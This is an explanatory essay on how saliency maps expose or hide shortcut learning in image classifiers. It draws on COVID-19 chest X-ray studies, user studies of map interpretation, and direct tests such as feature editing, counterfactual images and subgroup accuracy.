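### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

During the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 by combining positive X-rays from one source with negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained DenseNet-121 networks this way. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, gathered mostly from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from a single American hospital.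 On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

That drop showed that there was a problem but not what caused it. The researchers made saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows added by publishers, the image edges and the shoulders.

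They tested two of these suspicions by editing X-rays. In one pair of images, swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the negative X-ray's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. To check that pasting alone didn't cause this, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the output more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

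The saliency maps were useful here because they showed the researchers what to edit. The researchers examined the maps after a failed external test, and they had good reason to suspect a problem with how the dataset was assembled.

### How people read the maps

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated the classifier's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. One of the classifiers had learned to recognize backgrounds instead of breeds, because each breed in its training data always appeared against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a road for pugs.

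| Maps shown | Average rating, normal classifier | Average rating, classifier that learned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Most people who saw the biased classifier's maps said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Many still didn't firmly reject the classifier, and those who saw integrated gradients rated it slightly higher than the normal classifier. Participants did reject classifiers with scrambled training labels or a reset final layer, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, a clue that is missing when a biased classifier predicts correctly.

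The ratings for the other two methods fell considerably, which is more encouraging than the study's summary suggests. But everyone also saw the photographs with their odd backgrounds, and no group rated the classifiers without maps. Adebayo and colleagues included such a group in their 2022 study of 200 participants, some of whom were warned about possible shortcuts. The median rating of a biased classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had the warning. The maps made people less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only the group given both the warning and a concept-based explanation rejected it.

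When a saliency map highlights an unexpected region, people may look for a reason to justify it. Selvaraju and colleagues showed Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16's mistakes and remarked that "these mistakes seem justifiable". Some were, because the photographs were ambiguous. But the same habit can lead people to excuse a classifier that relies on a shortcut. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Grad-CAM highlighted the letter "R" on a COVID-19 X-ray. The paper recognises this as a problem and suggests three possible reasons: newer machines may print the letter more often, hospitals in badly affected regions may have used such machines, or staff may have found it easier to place the letter when patients lay face down. All three are plausible, and the map can't distinguish between them. A less careful reader could have come up with an equally plausible medical reason for the highlighted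 region.

People have even less reason to question a map that highlights the expected organ. *Fast automated detection of COVID-19 from medical images using convolutional neural networks* compares the centres of its highlighted areas with experts' marks and reports a correlation of 0.98 between their coordinates. But scanner noise also appears in the lung area of an image, so a classifier could be relying on that noise even when its map agrees well with radiologists' marks.

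A coarse map makes a classifier's bias easier to overlook. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted medically relevant areas such as the lower lungs, but finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

Selvaraju and colleagues report a more favourable result about trust. They showed 54 online workers maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Since guided backpropagation hardly depends on how a network chooses a class, the workers may have been judging the networks by how tidy their maps looked. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically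 impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a network's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

### Using maps to decide what to test

A saliency map can be useful without proving anything if it suggests something worth testing, as it did with the source tag and the side markers. False alarms do little harm when maps are used this way. If a map wrongly points to a tag, an engineer spends a few minutes editing the tag out and finds that the output stays the same. A missed shortcut does much more harm, because everyone who sees a clean-looking map may conclude that no test is needed.

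Examining many maps together reduces the number of missed shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked a shortcut in the CNN that had correctly relied on the horse, even though they had inspected its maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by eye. They then used a program to group the maps by similarity. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the image borders, where software had added padding to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the CNN's output.

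Newer methods summarise maps in other ways. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions within labelled segments, such as "sky" or "wheel", over many images. It found that a classifier relied on a shortcut that hardly affected its accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for shortcuts whose position varies between images, then alters the mapped regions to see whether the network's performance changes.

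Direct tests measure the suspected dependence itself, but each has its own requirements:

| Test | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the suspected feature | a suspicion and a realistic edit | anything nobody thought of editing |
| Counterfactual images | an image generator trained on the same kind of data | which of several simultaneous changes mattered |
| Accuracy by subgroup | a record of the feature for every test image | features that nobody recorded |

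A counterfactual image shows what a picture might look like if it belonged to another class. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse, without specifying which features to change. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The generator learns how the two sets of images differ, but the classifier may not use all of those differences. The researchers therefore ran the classifier on the altered X-rays, and it reliably gave them the opposite label. This shows that the changes together were enough to flip the label, and swapping only the markers then isolated the effect of that one change.

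People also seem to find counterfactual images easier to understand. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 participants, none of them medical experts, in which these images scored significantly higher than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Measuring accuracy by subgroup can reveal a shortcut without a heatmap, even if the shortcut has no location in the image. A classifier that used only gender to separate doctors from nurses would have a respectable overall accuracy of 85.5% on the search results. Splitting the results by gender would expose the shortcut, because the classifier would be right for every male doctor and female nurse and wrong for every female doctor and male nurse.

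A gap between subgroups isn't always due to a shortcut, because one machine may produce worse images. Bender and colleagues could rule this out because the gap almost disappeared when they trained on balanced data. The test also requires images of every combination. The first COVID-19 dataset had no positive X-rays from the hospital that supplied the negative ones, so the researchers had to edit images or find new data.

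New data can contain the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both their datasets. If men are more likely to test positive in both places, a classifier that partly uses sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital, and that accuracy will count as success in the external test. Measuring accuracy separately for men and women removes this advantage, because sex can't distinguish patients within either group.
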